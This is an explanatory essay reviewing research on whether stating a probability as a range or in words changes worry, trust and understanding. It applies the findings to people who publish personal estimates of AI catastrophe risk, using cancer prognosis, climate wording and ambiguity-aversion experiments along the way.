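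In Johnson and Slovic (1995), *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, residents of Eugene, Oregon, each read one invented news story about an environmental hazard, with or without a range of risk estimates. The three studies had 180 to 272 participants each. Johnson and Slovic concluded that people's reactions depended more on their general attitudes to risk than on how the story presented uncertainty. Some readers took a range as a sign of honesty, and others took it as a sign of incompetence. Later researchers often cite this work as evidence that ranges raise perceived risk and that people trust the upper figure most, but Johnson and Slovic's own summary is more cautious.

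Lowering the bottom of a range to zero can also increase worry. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that when Johnson and Slovic gave readers a range starting at zero, readers agreed on average that this meant the government could be wrong and the true risk was higher. They worried less when the lower figure was one in 10 million. The effect was small, but it is a reason to doubt that "0% to 40%" would be more comforting than "1% to 40%".

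Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein (2021), in *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization*, expected that adding a lower figure would make a risk seem smaller. They told some of 113 German students that power lines might cause 2,400 cases of childhood leukaemia a year worldwide, and told others that the number was 100 to 2,400. Adding the lower figure had no significant effect on perceived risk or on how frightening students found the text.

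That result fits the idea that people focus on the upper figure, but it would also fit if few students know whether 2,400 cases worldwide is a lot. A group that saw only the midpoint, 1,250, would have helped to separate the two explanations. If those students had been as frightened as the rest, the numbers would be very unlikely to have caused the fear. An experiment on environmental hazards by Kristine Kuhn (2000) also found no overall effect of a range on perceived risk.

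Ines is worse off than the German students in one respect. They saw the worst figure whichever version they read, but her old estimate was 20%, and her range adds a figure of 40%.

### Ranges around everyday statistics

The largest experiments on ranges are about news and official statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

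In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. The unemployment text estimated that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Some participants saw only this estimate, some also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and some also read that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then marked on a "feeling thermometer" how the information made them feel. Neither the range nor the verbal statement had a significant effect on their feelings, although both made the number seem less certain.

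The BBC test ran in a real news story from October 2019. Readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Their emotional state was about the same in each case (p = 0.65).

With samples this large, a strong general dislike of ranges would probably have shown up. But few people worry about whether unemployment is 3.7% or 4.1%. The upper figure in these ranges was barely worse than the central one, so the experiments can't show how people would react to a range whose upper figure is a 40% chance of human extinction.

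The results on trust matter more for someone who publishes a p(doom). Across the four online experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while stating the uncertainty explicitly in words lowered it by 0.55. A range hardly affected trust in the people behind the number. In one experiment, readers trusted "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" about as much as a plain 116,000, but they had less trust in "between 17,000 and 215,000", which omits the central figure.

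This suggests writing "20%, with a range of 5% to 40%" instead of the range alone. Han's group and the Dutch team didn't test how that combination affects worry; their participants saw either a single figure or a range. It could worry people less than a range alone, because the best guess gives them a figure to focus on other than the upper one.

Van der Bles and colleagues also halved and doubled the width of a range, but this made little difference to how uncertain the number seemed. They suspected that readers had no way to tell a wide range from a narrow one. That may be true of unemployment figures, but a range of 5% to 40% is obviously wide.

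### Uncertainty about a new disease

In *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Han (2021) studied a threat that people did fear, surveying 1,497 American adults in May and June 2020. Each read one of five messages about the disease. A control message gave basic facts. Another added that scientists were uncertain about how severe the pandemic would be, how it would develop and whether it could be controlled. The other three included this uncertainty and a passage that presented uncertainty as normal and expected, offered hope about future advances, or appealed to readers' concern for others.

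The message about uncertainty made participants worry more about catching COVID-19 in the next month and think they were more likely to catch it. The effects were small. The choice of message explained about 1% of the variation in worry.

Adding hope did not help, and people who read the hopeful version still worried more than the control group, by 0.27 standard deviations. For people who read the version that presented uncertainty as normal, the gap was 0.10 and not significant. But their worry was not significantly lower than that of people who read the plain message about uncertainty, so Han's conclusion that the wording had neutralised the aversion to ambiguity is too strong. Han's group had found no benefit from the same strategy in an earlier experiment on an imaginary pandemic.

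None of the messages used a numerical range, and they conveyed more than an imprecise probability. Someone who reads that scientists don't know whether a pandemic can be controlled might worry more because that fact is itself alarming. The equivalent message about AI would be that nobody knows whether superintelligence can be controlled, which is a different kind of statement from "5% to 40%".

The reasoning behind the "normal and expected" passage may still be useful. According to one theory, ambiguity bothers people because it makes them feel less competent, especially compared with somebody who knows more. In betting experiments by Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin, people minded an unknown probability less when they learned that nobody else knew it either. So Ines might be calmer if she thinks her range is wide because nobody knows the answer, rather than because she is missing something others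 know. But the readers of September 2026 had reason to suspect that Evan Hubinger and other insiders knew things about AI that they didn't. If the theory is right, that suspicion would make the uncertainty harder to bear.

### Imprecision and disagreement

A range in a news story often hides a disagreement. When a reporter writes that experts put the risk at 5% to 95%, some experts believe it is close to 5%, others believe it is close to 95%, and perhaps nobody is unsure across the whole range. *An Experimental Investigation of Treatment Decisions under Ambiguity and Conflict* (Shou, Gulliver and colleagues, 2025) compared reactions to this kind of disagreement with reactions to uncertainty across a range.

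In a May 2020 study, 805 Australians chose between two imaginary treatments for COVID-19. Half of them read estimates of the share of patients who would be cured, and half read estimates of the share who would remain ill. For one treatment, two medical experiments both gave an estimate of 50%. For the other, some participants read that both experiments gave a range of 35% to 65%, while others read that one experiment gave 35% and the other 65%. The midpoint was always 50%.

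People generally preferred a treatment with a precise figure to one with a range, and they avoided treatments whose experiments conflicted more than those whose experiments agreed on a range. They also trusted the conflicting experiments less. When the figures described patients who would remain ill, the preference for 50% over a range of 35% to 65% was no longer significant. This fits other evidence that people can react differently to ranges around high probabilities of loss.

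Participants also filled in a standard anxiety questionnaire. When the figures described remaining ill, more anxious people trusted the uncertain treatment less, though their choice of treatment did not differ in the same way. Shou and colleagues suggest that this distrust may lead anxious people to search for more information, sometimes excessively. Online health information is often ambiguous too, so it may prolong the search. Somebody who reads one p(doom) after another could get caught in the same kind of search. This is a hypothesis, because the experiment measured preferences and trust, and did not ask how worried people were afterwards or what they went on to read.

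People seem to cope better with one source that admits uncertainty than with several that contradict each other. A worried reader therefore has reason to treat "my estimate is 5% to 40%" and "experts say anything from 5% to 40%" as different statements.

### When people choose their own range

The researchers in all these experiments supplied the numbers, but Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, asked people for their own. They added questions to the 2016 round of the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Respondents first gave the percentage chance that they would develop dementia late in life, then said whether they meant that number exactly or had rounded or approximated it. Those who had rounded or approximated it could then give either an exact figure or a range.

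Nearly half the respondents were imprecise about their probability of developing dementia. Similar shares were imprecise about whether they would enter a nursing home or buy long-term care insurance. The ordinary survey question, which accepts only one number, would not have shown this.

People who had rounded or approximated tended to give first answers that were too high when the probability was small and too low when it was large. Someone whose considered answer is 3%, for example, might first say 10%. Asking for a range may help partly because it makes people think again.

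Writing down a range adds no uncertainty for people who already think in ranges. If Ines has always felt that the risk is somewhere between 5% and 40%, then "20%" was the less natural statement, and she may have spent some effort defending it to herself. The other half of the respondents would have had to invent a range, so the upper figure would be new to them. The two groups would probably feel differently about switching from a number to a range. The survey can't test this because the researchers wanted to better predict who buys insurance and did not study worry.

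The share of imprecise answers also depended on the question. *Precise or imprecise probabilities?* (2022), the journal version of the study, reports that this share fell substantially when respondents estimated their need for long-term care assuming they knew whether they would have dementia. Much of the imprecision in their answers about care must have come from uncertainty about dementia.

### How far the results apply to p(doom)

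None of these experiments found that replacing a single figure with a range lowered worry on average. The closest result came from the number line in the 2011 experiment, but that advantage disappeared when Han's group changed the design. Most of the evidence points to no change or a small rise in worry. The COVID-19 messages raised worry by about 0.2 standard deviations, which would be hard for one person to notice. If two groups differ by that much, a random member of the more worried group will be more worried than a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were the same.

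In the focus groups and the shopping-mall answers, some people reacted strongly to ranges, in opposite directions. Optimism seems to be part of the reason, and people also differ in how well they cope with not knowing (psychologists call great difficulty with this intolerance of uncertainty). A range could help one person and upset another even if the average effect is zero.

Ambiguity aversion has also tended to be clearer when people compare a precise option with an imprecise one side by side. Ellsberg's players, the focus groups, the shoppers in Greensboro and the Australians choosing a treatment all did this. Results were weaker or less consistent when each person saw only one version, as in the Dutch replication, the leukaemia study and the tests with official statistics. Most people who read a range in the news see only the range. But Ines has lived with "20%" and would know what she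 was giving up, so her position is closer to a side-by-side comparison, and the weaker results are a less reliable guide to how she would feel.

The risks in these studies were mostly small, too. The cancer estimates were at most 13%, and the pollution risks were a few hundred in a million. The one range around 50% was for the chance that patients would be cured of an illness, not the chance that everyone would die. The range of 5% to 13% is also narrow enough that people would respond in much the same way to either end, such as by going for screening, whereas Ines might make different decisions about her career or having children at 5% than at 40%.

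The studies of worry measured it only once, usually within minutes of showing people the number. A single rating can't capture rumination, which can go on for weeks or months.

Research published in 2026 used daily diaries and repeated surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic to track how ambiguous people found information about the disease and how they judged their own risk. Finding the information ambiguous at one point generally did not predict a later change in judged risk. But the link between ambiguity and judged risk at any given time reversed over two years. People who saw more ambiguity tended to judge their risk as higher early on and lower later. The researchers interpret this as a shift from pessimism to motivated reasoning, in which people use uncertainty to support a conclusion they want to reach.

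## Ranges when the odds are grave

If people can use uncertainty to support the conclusion they want, a range might comfort someone who already expects the worst. A person with a 9% risk of colon cancer will probably never get it, so a range of 5% to 13% mainly shows them that their risk could be higher. A person told their risk is 60% already has bad news, and a range lets them hope that the true risk is lower.

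Ines's friend Marek (also invented) puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 60%. Geoffrey Hinton's own impression and Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate are similar. Nobody seems to have tested whether someone like Marek would worry less if he wrote "30% to 85%" instead. But economists have studied how people choose between known and unknown odds of a loss, and doctors have tried giving ranges to people with incurable cancer.

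### Unlikely and likely losses

Ellsberg's players bet on a win that was about as likely as not, and most later experiments used similar bets. *Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) reviews the wider literature, including the smaller number of experiments on losses and unlikely outcomes. In those experiments, people tended to avoid unknown odds when a loss was unlikely and to accept or even prefer them when it was likely (usually a chance of about 50%). One possible reason for accepting them is the hope that they will turn out better than known bad odds.

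Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann tested this pattern on 501 people in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (2015), published in final form in 2018 as *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*. In the loss conditions, each participant started with €20. One bag held 100 chips, a known number of them red, and drawing a red chip cost €20. The other held 100 chips in an unknown mix of colours, and drawing the participant's own colour cost €20. Participants had picked this colour before they knew the rules, so they had no reason to think it rarer or more common than the others. Their chance of losing was therefore 50% with two possible colours and 10% with ten.

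Participants first chose a bag. They then made a series of similar choices in which the known chance of losing rose step by step. These choices showed what known risk they found as bad as the unknown one.

| | 10% chance of losing | 50% chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the unknown bag (everyone) | 63% | 48% |
| Indifferent, judging by the list | 67% | 78% |
| Chose the unknown bag (people who weren't indifferent) | 28% | 65% |
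| Known risk these people found equally bad (median) | 15% | 43% |

Most people were roughly indifferent. The rest followed the expected pattern, but they numbered only 25 at the 10% level and 17 at the 50% level. Eleven of those 17 chose the unknown bag, which could easily be chance, although the 43% is significantly below 50%.

The main exception is the top row, where 63% chose the unknown bag even though the pattern predicts that most people will avoid it when a loss is unlikely. By subtraction, about 39 of the 48 "indifferent" people at that level chose it. Many of them may have had a preference too weak to show up on the list.

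Matching bets about winning €20 also gave figures of 15% and 43%. People who had a preference seem to have treated an unknown 10% as somewhat higher and an unknown 50% as somewhat lower, whether they stood to win or lose. If this carries over to p(doom), a range would make a small estimate feel a little larger and a large one a little smaller. The shift would probably be modest, since both medians were the smallest changes in those directions that the list could measure. Ines's 20% falls between the two levels, so the experiment gives no clear prediction for her.

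Another bet had graver odds, with a 90% chance of losing €10 and a 10% chance of winning €10. Of the 70 people who faced it, 67% chose the unknown bag. Kocher and colleagues call this their only robust result for bets that mix gains and losses. This bet is the closest in their experiment to Marek's situation, though the small chance of a win may also have attracted people.

l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the charts*, studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries. They found ambiguity aversion for gains everywhere and much weaker aversion for losses. But weaker aversion would only make a range less unpleasant for Marek. To comfort him, it would have to make him prefer the unknown odds, and the evidence that people do this is less consistent.

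These experiments also measured choices about small sums of money, not worry. Marek can't choose between a future with known odds and one with unknown odds. People with a serious illness are in a position more like his, because they can't opt out of the risk either.

### Gould's eight months

In July 1982 the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer. His doctor told him that the medical literature contained nothing really worth reading. Gould went to Harvard's medical library anyway and read that the disease was incurable and that median survival was eight months after diagnosis. He described what happened next in *The Median Isn't the Message*, an essay in his 1991 book *Bully for Brontosaurus* that the American Medical Association's ethics journal reprinted in 2013.

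Gould sat stunned for about fifteen minutes, then started to think about what the figure meant. Eight months was the median survival time, so half of patients lived longer. He suspected that most people would read the figure as "I will probably be dead in eight months". Gould had good reason to expect to outlive the median because he was young, doctors had found the disease relatively early, and he would get excellent treatment.

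The median also doesn't show how much longer the other half live. The shorter half of the survival times must fall between zero and eight months, while the longer half can stretch over many years. For example, if eleven patients lived for 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 11, 16, 24, 48 and 120 months, their median survival would be 8 months, but their mean would be about 22 months because a few lived much longer than the rest. Statisticians call such a distribution right-skewed.

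Gould looked up the real distribution and found a small tail that ran for several years beyond the median. He wrote that he "breathed a very long sigh of relief". He also noted that the statistics applied to conventional treatment, but he was about to start an experimental one. He died in 2002, twenty years after the diagnosis.

Gould felt better because he learned how survival times varied and where he was likely to fall among them, and both gave him sound reason to expect more time. He didn't blur "eight months" into "somewhere between a few weeks and a few years". The same reading could have upset an older patient with a late diagnosis, who might have learned that eight months was optimistic. Gould's story is also well known partly because he survived to tell it. Patients who did the same research and died within the year are unlikely to have published essays about it.

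### Three scenarios instead of a median

A group of Australian cancer researchers, including Martin Stockler and Belinda Kiely, turned something like Gould's reasoning into a method that doctors can use. The oncologist estimates the median survival of similar patients, and simple multiples of that figure give three scenarios:

| Scenario | Survival time | Share of patients expected |
|---|---|---|
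| Worst case | Up to a quarter of the median | About 10% |
| Most likely | Half the median to double the median | About 50% |
| Best case | Three times the median or longer | About 10% |

The remaining patients fall between the scenarios. For a median of eight months, the worst case is under two months, the most likely case is four to sixteen months, and the best case is two years or more.

The researchers first surveyed 505 people with experience of cancer, about half from clinics and half from a breast cancer network. The survey described two ways of explaining life expectancy to an imaginary patient with advanced cancer.

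| Respondents who agreed that the explanation would… | Three scenarios | Median only |
|---|---|---|
| Be helpful | 93% | 69% |
| Convey hope | 68% | 44% |
| Reassure | 60% | 40% |
| Upset people | 24% | 36% |

For their own prognosis, 88% of respondents wanted all three scenarios and 5% wanted only the median. Among respondents with breast cancer, 31% thought the scenarios would upset people, compared with 13% of the others. In a separate survey, 412 cancer outpatients rated possible phrasings from 1 to 6. The median alone averaged 3.2, and a version that added a typical range and the best and worst cases averaged 3.8.

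These differences are large, but respondents were judging an explanation and guessing how it would affect someone. In *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer* (Nahm, Stockler and colleagues, 2022), 33 oncologists gave 222 patients three scenarios for their own life expectancy. Of the 146 patients who returned a questionnaire, 91% found the explanation helpful, 64% found it reassuring and 56% said it gave them hope. But 41% said it upset them and 30% said it made them worried or anxious. At least a quarter of the patients found it both helpful and upsetting. The oncologists thought the information had upset the patient in only 16% of consultations.

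The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the median alone would have upset more people. It also included only patients who wanted numbers, and 55 of the 201 who agreed to take part didn't return the questionnaire.

The scenarios were accurate, even though only 27% of the oncologists' single estimates came within a third of the patient's actual survival time. Of the patients, 7% died within their worst-case scenario, 51% died within the most likely one and 13% lived into the best-case one, close to the intended shares. The patients who took hope from the best case were therefore relying on a real possibility.

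Researchers in the Netherlands ran a randomised experiment to test whether the scenarios change how people feel. The participants were 1,036 adults, with an average age of 66, who had never had cancer. Each watched one of eight videos in which an oncologist talks to a man with advanced oesophageal cancer, and imagined being the patient. They rated their anxiety and other emotions just before and just after the video.

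In six of the videos, the oncologist gave a prognosis. Some viewers heard only the standard estimate, some also heard the best case, and some heard the best and worst cases. Adding these cases had no significant effect on anxiety, other emotions, hopelessness or satisfaction with the information. In another video, the oncologist said that survival was unpredictable. This didn't significantly change viewers' emotions compared with giving a prognosis or avoiding the subject.

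The experiment was large enough to detect a small-to-medium effect, but its versions may not have been distinct enough. Among viewers who heard only the standard estimate, 60% thought they had heard additional scenarios. Healthy people watching an actor may also react less strongly than patients. Still, the experiment measured anxiety directly, and its results don't support the idea that best and worst cases calm people, although the evidence does show that people prefer to have them.

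All of these comparisons kept the central estimate and added to it, whereas Marek would be removing his.

### From survival times to extinction

Marek's range describes a different kind of uncertainty from the doctors' scenarios, though the two look alike. Patients with the same diagnosis die at different times, and the doctors' best case describes the tenth who live longest, so an oncologist can point to real examples. In *Communication about Prognosis during Patient-Initiated Second Opinion Consultations in Advanced Cancer Care*, a woman with breast cancer hears that average survival is two to three years but that some women are still alive after fifteen.

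Human extinction can happen only once, so Marek's 30% and 85% are two opinions about the probability of a single event. They differ from a range of survival times for patients, some of whom do live much longer than most. If Marek thinks 30%, 60% and 85% are equally plausible, they average about 58%, so the range leaves him almost exactly where he started.

Marek can't place himself in a lucky subgroup either. Gould's age and early diagnosis gave him better prospects than other patients, but for the risk Marek is estimating, everyone alive shares the same outcome. He might discover that alignment is easier than he thought, or that governments are taking the risk more seriously. Either discovery would be a good reason to feel better, but also to lower his best guess. Widening the range without learning anything gives him no reason to do either.

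Gould's point about treatment applies better to p(doom). Survival statistics describe what happens under particular circumstances, and a p(doom) similarly depends on assumptions about what companies and governments will do. If they act differently, the old figure may no longer apply.

The timing of a catastrophe also resembles Gould's case, because it does have a distribution. Suppose Marek puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% by 2040, 40% by 2060 and 60% by 2100. If he feels that everyone will be dead by 2040, he is misreading his own estimates much as Gould feared people would misread the median. His estimates imply an 80% chance of getting past 2040 without a catastrophe and a 40% chance of getting past 2100. Writing out these chances might relieve him without changing anything he believes. It wouldn't help someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years, because their own figures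 would be mostly bad news.

### Reading a range the way one wants

A range could still comfort Marek if he pays more attention to its lower end. *Seeing what you want to see* (Dieckmann and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies of how people interpret a range when nobody explains which values in it are more likely. People's motivations and worldviews affected which values they thought were more likely. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for numeracy and fluid intelligence (roughly, skill at reasoning through new problems), so being good with numbers doesn't seem to remove it.

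Marek could read "30% to 85%" as "probably about 40%" because he would like it to be true. His worry might fall, but so would his estimate of the risk, without any new evidence. If 60% was the best reading of what he knew, he would have become calmer by becoming less accurate. If 60% was too high, he might end up closer to the truth by luck. Someone who expects disaster might instead read the range as "probably about 80%" and worry more.

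Marek could check for this by writing down his best guess before he switches to a range and making another a month later. If his guess is still 60% and he worries less, the range has probably helped him without distorting his estimate. If it has fallen to 40% and he can't name anything he has learned since, wishful thinking is a likely explanation.

Dieckmann and colleagues also found that the bias weakened when they made the correct interpretation clear. One way to do that is to write the best guess beside the range, which should protect Marek's accuracy. But if his relief came from favouring the 30%, seeing the best guess would remove some of it. So it is hard to promise that a range will comfort people without making them less accurate when the odds are grave.

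### The cost of hope

Even justified hope can make it harder to come to terms with a bad situation. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months, starting a week after a colostomy, an operation that diverts waste through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. Some patients had a permanent colostomy, while others had a chance of reversal.

Patients with a permanent colostomy became happier over time, while those who might have it reversed adapted less well. George Loewenstein said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Optimism: Bad for Your Health?* that hope "has a major downside and can prevent happiness". One explanation is that people who think a hardship may be temporary keep comparing their lives with the ones they hope to get back, while people who know it is permanent get on with their lives.

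The researchers couldn't randomly assign patients to have a permanent colostomy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the illness that led to the operation. The patients were also adapting to an operation that had already changed their daily lives. Marek's daily life hasn't changed in that way, and the event he is waiting for may never happen.

The result also matters less for Marek than for someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe. With the risk at 60%, he already has a 40% chance of a good outcome to hope for, and a range doesn't add to it. But someone who believes the risk is 97% and has mostly accepted that might find "70% to 99%" harder to live with, because they may start wondering again whether things could turn out well. That doesn't justify claiming more certainty than the evidence supports, and someone who gives up hope may also stop trying to reduce the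 risk.

Hope based on the lower figure is also easy to lose. In interviews for *Perspectives of Patients With Relapsed and Refractory Acute Myeloid Leukemia*, a few patients described hearing optimistic information early on and being distressed later, when a cure became less likely. One wished that the doctors had waited until they "knew all the facts". Marek could have the same experience every time a more capable AI model comes out. If he has been taking comfort in the 30%, he loses that comfort when news moves his range to "45% to 90%", even if his best guess has risen by only a few points.

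## Words in place of numbers

If Marek wrote "there's a serious danger" instead of "60%" or "30% to 85%", he would have no figures to revise when a new AI model came out. That is probably the main appeal of a verbal probability for someone who keeps rechecking a number. But a phrase also directs attention, either to the event or to the chance that it won't happen, and it often implies what the listener should do. Two phrases that people translate into the same percentage can therefore have different effects.

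### How much the meaning varies

Some of the best-studied phrases come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. On its official scale, "likely" means a probability above 66% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability its writers had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the writers could have meant.

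Some volunteers had no guidance, while others could open the panel's table of definitions whenever they liked. The researchers then compared each person's range with the official one:

| Person's range | "Likely", no table | "Likely", with table | "Very unlikely", no table | "Very unlikely", with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely within the official range | 8% | 16% | 5% | 8% |
| Partly within it | 74% | 70% | 45% | 40% |
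| Entirely outside it | 19% | 13% | 51% | 52% |

About half of the participants thought "very unlikely" meant a range of probabilities entirely above 10%, and the table of definitions didn't help. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences had a confusing double negative, but answers didn't differ systematically between sentences that used the same phrase.

People also read both high and low phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Budescu's group later repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same tendency in every sample, according to a summary prepared for the IPCC (2016). Readers therefore exaggerate small risks. Someone told that an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely" may come away with a higher figure than the speaker had in mind.

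Professionals also disagree about what probability words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters in Scotland took "likely" to mean 50% or less. The lowest estimate was that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of health research, found that people on average took "rare" to mean a 10% risk. In European medicine leaflets, a "rare" side effect affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

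The official scales don't match either. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%, while US intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. Both the IPCC and NATO would call Ines's 20% "unlikely", though she probably wouldn't choose that word for a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. Most such scales have between five and nine symmetrical steps, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, so they distinguish poorly between small risks. NATO's lowest term, "highly unlikely", covers everything under 10%, so someone who puts extinction at 9% and someone who puts it at one in a million would have to use the same phrase.

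People interpret probability words much closer to their official meaning when the numbers appear beside them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and measured how far each person's range for a probability word overlapped with the official one. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the range followed in brackets. A link to a table of definitions did not substantially improve the overlap. In an earlier study by Budescu's group, people had opened such a table only one time in eight.

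The word may be unnecessary when a number is given. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, told 1,202 people about an invented humanitarian crisis in which half of 1,000 displaced civilians might die. Some read an intelligence analyst's forecast that this was "likely", some read that it had a 60% to 90% chance, and some read both. Others read low-probability versions, or versions about half the civilians surviving. People who saw numbers came much closer to the intended probability than people who saw only the word, and adding the word to the numbers didn't improve accuracy further. If Ines only wants a friend to know her credence, she doesn't need to add "a real chance" to "20%".

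### Which way a phrase points

In the 1990s, the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed that probability phrases have a direction, meaning that they draw attention either to an event happening or to it not happening. When asked to finish the sentence "there is a small chance of a flood, because…", most people give a reason why it might flood, such as heavy rain, but after "a flood is unlikely, because…", they give a reason why it might not.

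*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent work on using words in place of numbers. It reports six main experiments and two supplementary ones, with 4,150 people in total. In the second experiment, 481 UK residents read climate forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility".

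| | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability people took it to mean | 24% | 19% |
| Gave a reason against the event | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Applied it to a sea-level rise that no model had produced | 60% | 11% |

Readers took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher probability, yet nearly all of them thought of reasons why the event wouldn't happen. Results were similar in the first experiment, where 301 people interpreted four phrases, each as a probability between 15% and 19% on average.

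The last two rows of the table may have a common explanation. People often say "unlikely" to contradict a bolder claim, and they also use it for outcomes beyond anything the data support. In an older experiment that Juanchich and colleagues describe, people tended to call a 30% probability "unlikely" when it followed somebody else's estimate of 50%, and "a chance" when it followed an estimate of 10%.

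Someone with a p(doom) of 10% could easily describe it in different words to different people. They might tell Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gives a figure above 95%, that extinction is unlikely, and tell a relative who has never considered the matter that there is a real chance of it. A journalist who heard both conversations could wrongly report that the person had changed their mind.

In the third experiment, 414 people read invented newspaper headlines in which a climate scientist described a possible temperature rise in Australia. When the scientist called it "a small possibility" instead of "unlikely", people thought many more scientists would agree (a difference of 1.17 standard deviations) and that the evidence was stronger. For a forecast of less rain in Africa, the difference in perceived agreement was only 0.21 standard deviations, and perceived evidence did not differ significantly.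 The fourth experiment, with 497 people, compared forecasts that certain outcomes were "unlikely" with equivalent forecasts that the opposite was "likely". People thought the "likely" versions had more scientific support.

The last two experiments also measured concern. In the fifth, 802 people read one of four statements, attributed to the IPCC, about warming of 3°C: that it was unlikely, that it had a small probability, that its probability was 10% to 33%, or that temperatures were likely not to reach that level. The "small probability" and numerical versions made people think about the warming happening, while the other two made them think about it not happening. But all four groups were about equally concerned. One participant remarked that the negative wording could cause alarm because it sounded like denial.

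The sixth experiment, with 873 people, did find more concern about climate change when a temperature forecast used the positive phrase. There is strong evidence that a phrase's direction changes what people think about, but mixed evidence that it changes how concerned they are. Direction may also affect what people do. In a computer game that Juanchich and colleagues cite, players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability".

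The result for "10% to 33%" matters for p(doom) because it suggests that even low percentages direct attention to the event. Ines's "20%" makes people think about catastrophe, as "a real chance" would. "Unlikely" would make them think of reasons things might go well, such as progress in alignment research, without requiring a lower credence. If Ines mostly dwells on the ways AI could kill everyone, it might help her to complete the sentence "a catastrophe is unlikely, because…", though no experiment seems to have tried this with people who are worried about AI. The exercise works better in a private notebook than in public, where others would probably think she was dismissing the risk.

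They might think so because a phrase often implies advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 258 people to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock. Some advisers said the stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, and others said it had "about a 20% chance". When the stock rose, people found the adviser who had given the number more credible. When it fell, they preferred the one who had said "unlikely". People had apparently taken "unlikely" to mean "don't buy", which was bad advice if the stock rose and good advice if it fell. In a second experiment, words conveyed the implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly.

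By the same logic, "extinction is unlikely" can sound like "don't worry about it", which is advice most people who put the risk at 20% would not give. Collins and Mandel recommend that experts state forecasts as numbers and argue separately for what people should do. An expert might then say "20% by 2100, and I think governments should require outside oversight", and a listener could accept either part without the other.

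### "A real chance of extinction"

People also assign a higher probability to the same words when they describe a worse outcome, according to a 2011 study by Adam Harris and Adam Corner. Earlier work by Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag seems to contradict this, because people in their study took an "unlikely" hurricane to be less probable than an "unlikely" rain shower. But hurricanes are also rarer than showers, and people take rarity into account. Harris and Corner tried to separate the effects of severity and rarity. Extinction is as severe as an outcome can be, which would raise the probability people assign, but it has never happened to humans, which would lower it. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

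Speakers also adjust their words to the stakes. Some of the avalanche forecasters may have considered even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche high enough to call "likely".

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and tells two friends that there is "a real chance of extinction". The researcher would use that phrase about rain only if the probability were at least 30%, but 5% seems enormous when everyone might die. One friend, used to hearing the phrase about rain, starts from 30% and goes up to 40% because the subject is so grave. The other settles on 1% because people have often wrongly predicted the end of the world. The friends' estimates differ by a factor of 40, and neither is 5%. The first friend's estimate combines two errors, because the researcher used a strong phrase for a low probability and the friend then read it as even stronger.

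Both friends would probably still pick up some of the message. "A real chance" draws attention to the event happening, so they would think about how it could happen. "Real" also implies that somebody has wrongly dismissed the risk, and the whole sentence conveys that they should take it seriously. "5%" conveys less of this. The phrase is a reasonable choice if the researcher cares more about getting the friends to pay attention than about giving them an accurate figure, but it becomes a problem when a friend later repeats it as an estimate.

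### Side effects and food scares

Peter Knapp and colleagues compared words and numbers more directly in a 2016 experiment on medicine leaflets, which Mandel and Irwin describe. Some people read that a side effect of a cancer treatment would affect "up to 1 in 10" patients. Others read the same figure with a label such as "common" in front of it. Both groups overestimated the risk, but the group that saw the label overestimated it by much more, and its answers varied more.

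*Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* (2020) tested the reverse change, adding a number to a word. People who read only that a side effect was "very common" estimated its probability at 75% on average. Those who read "very common, 40 out of 100" gave an average estimate of 54% and rated the side effect as less likely to happen. Their average was still above the stated 40%. The word may have raised their estimates, as in Knapp's experiment, but this study had no group that saw the number alone.

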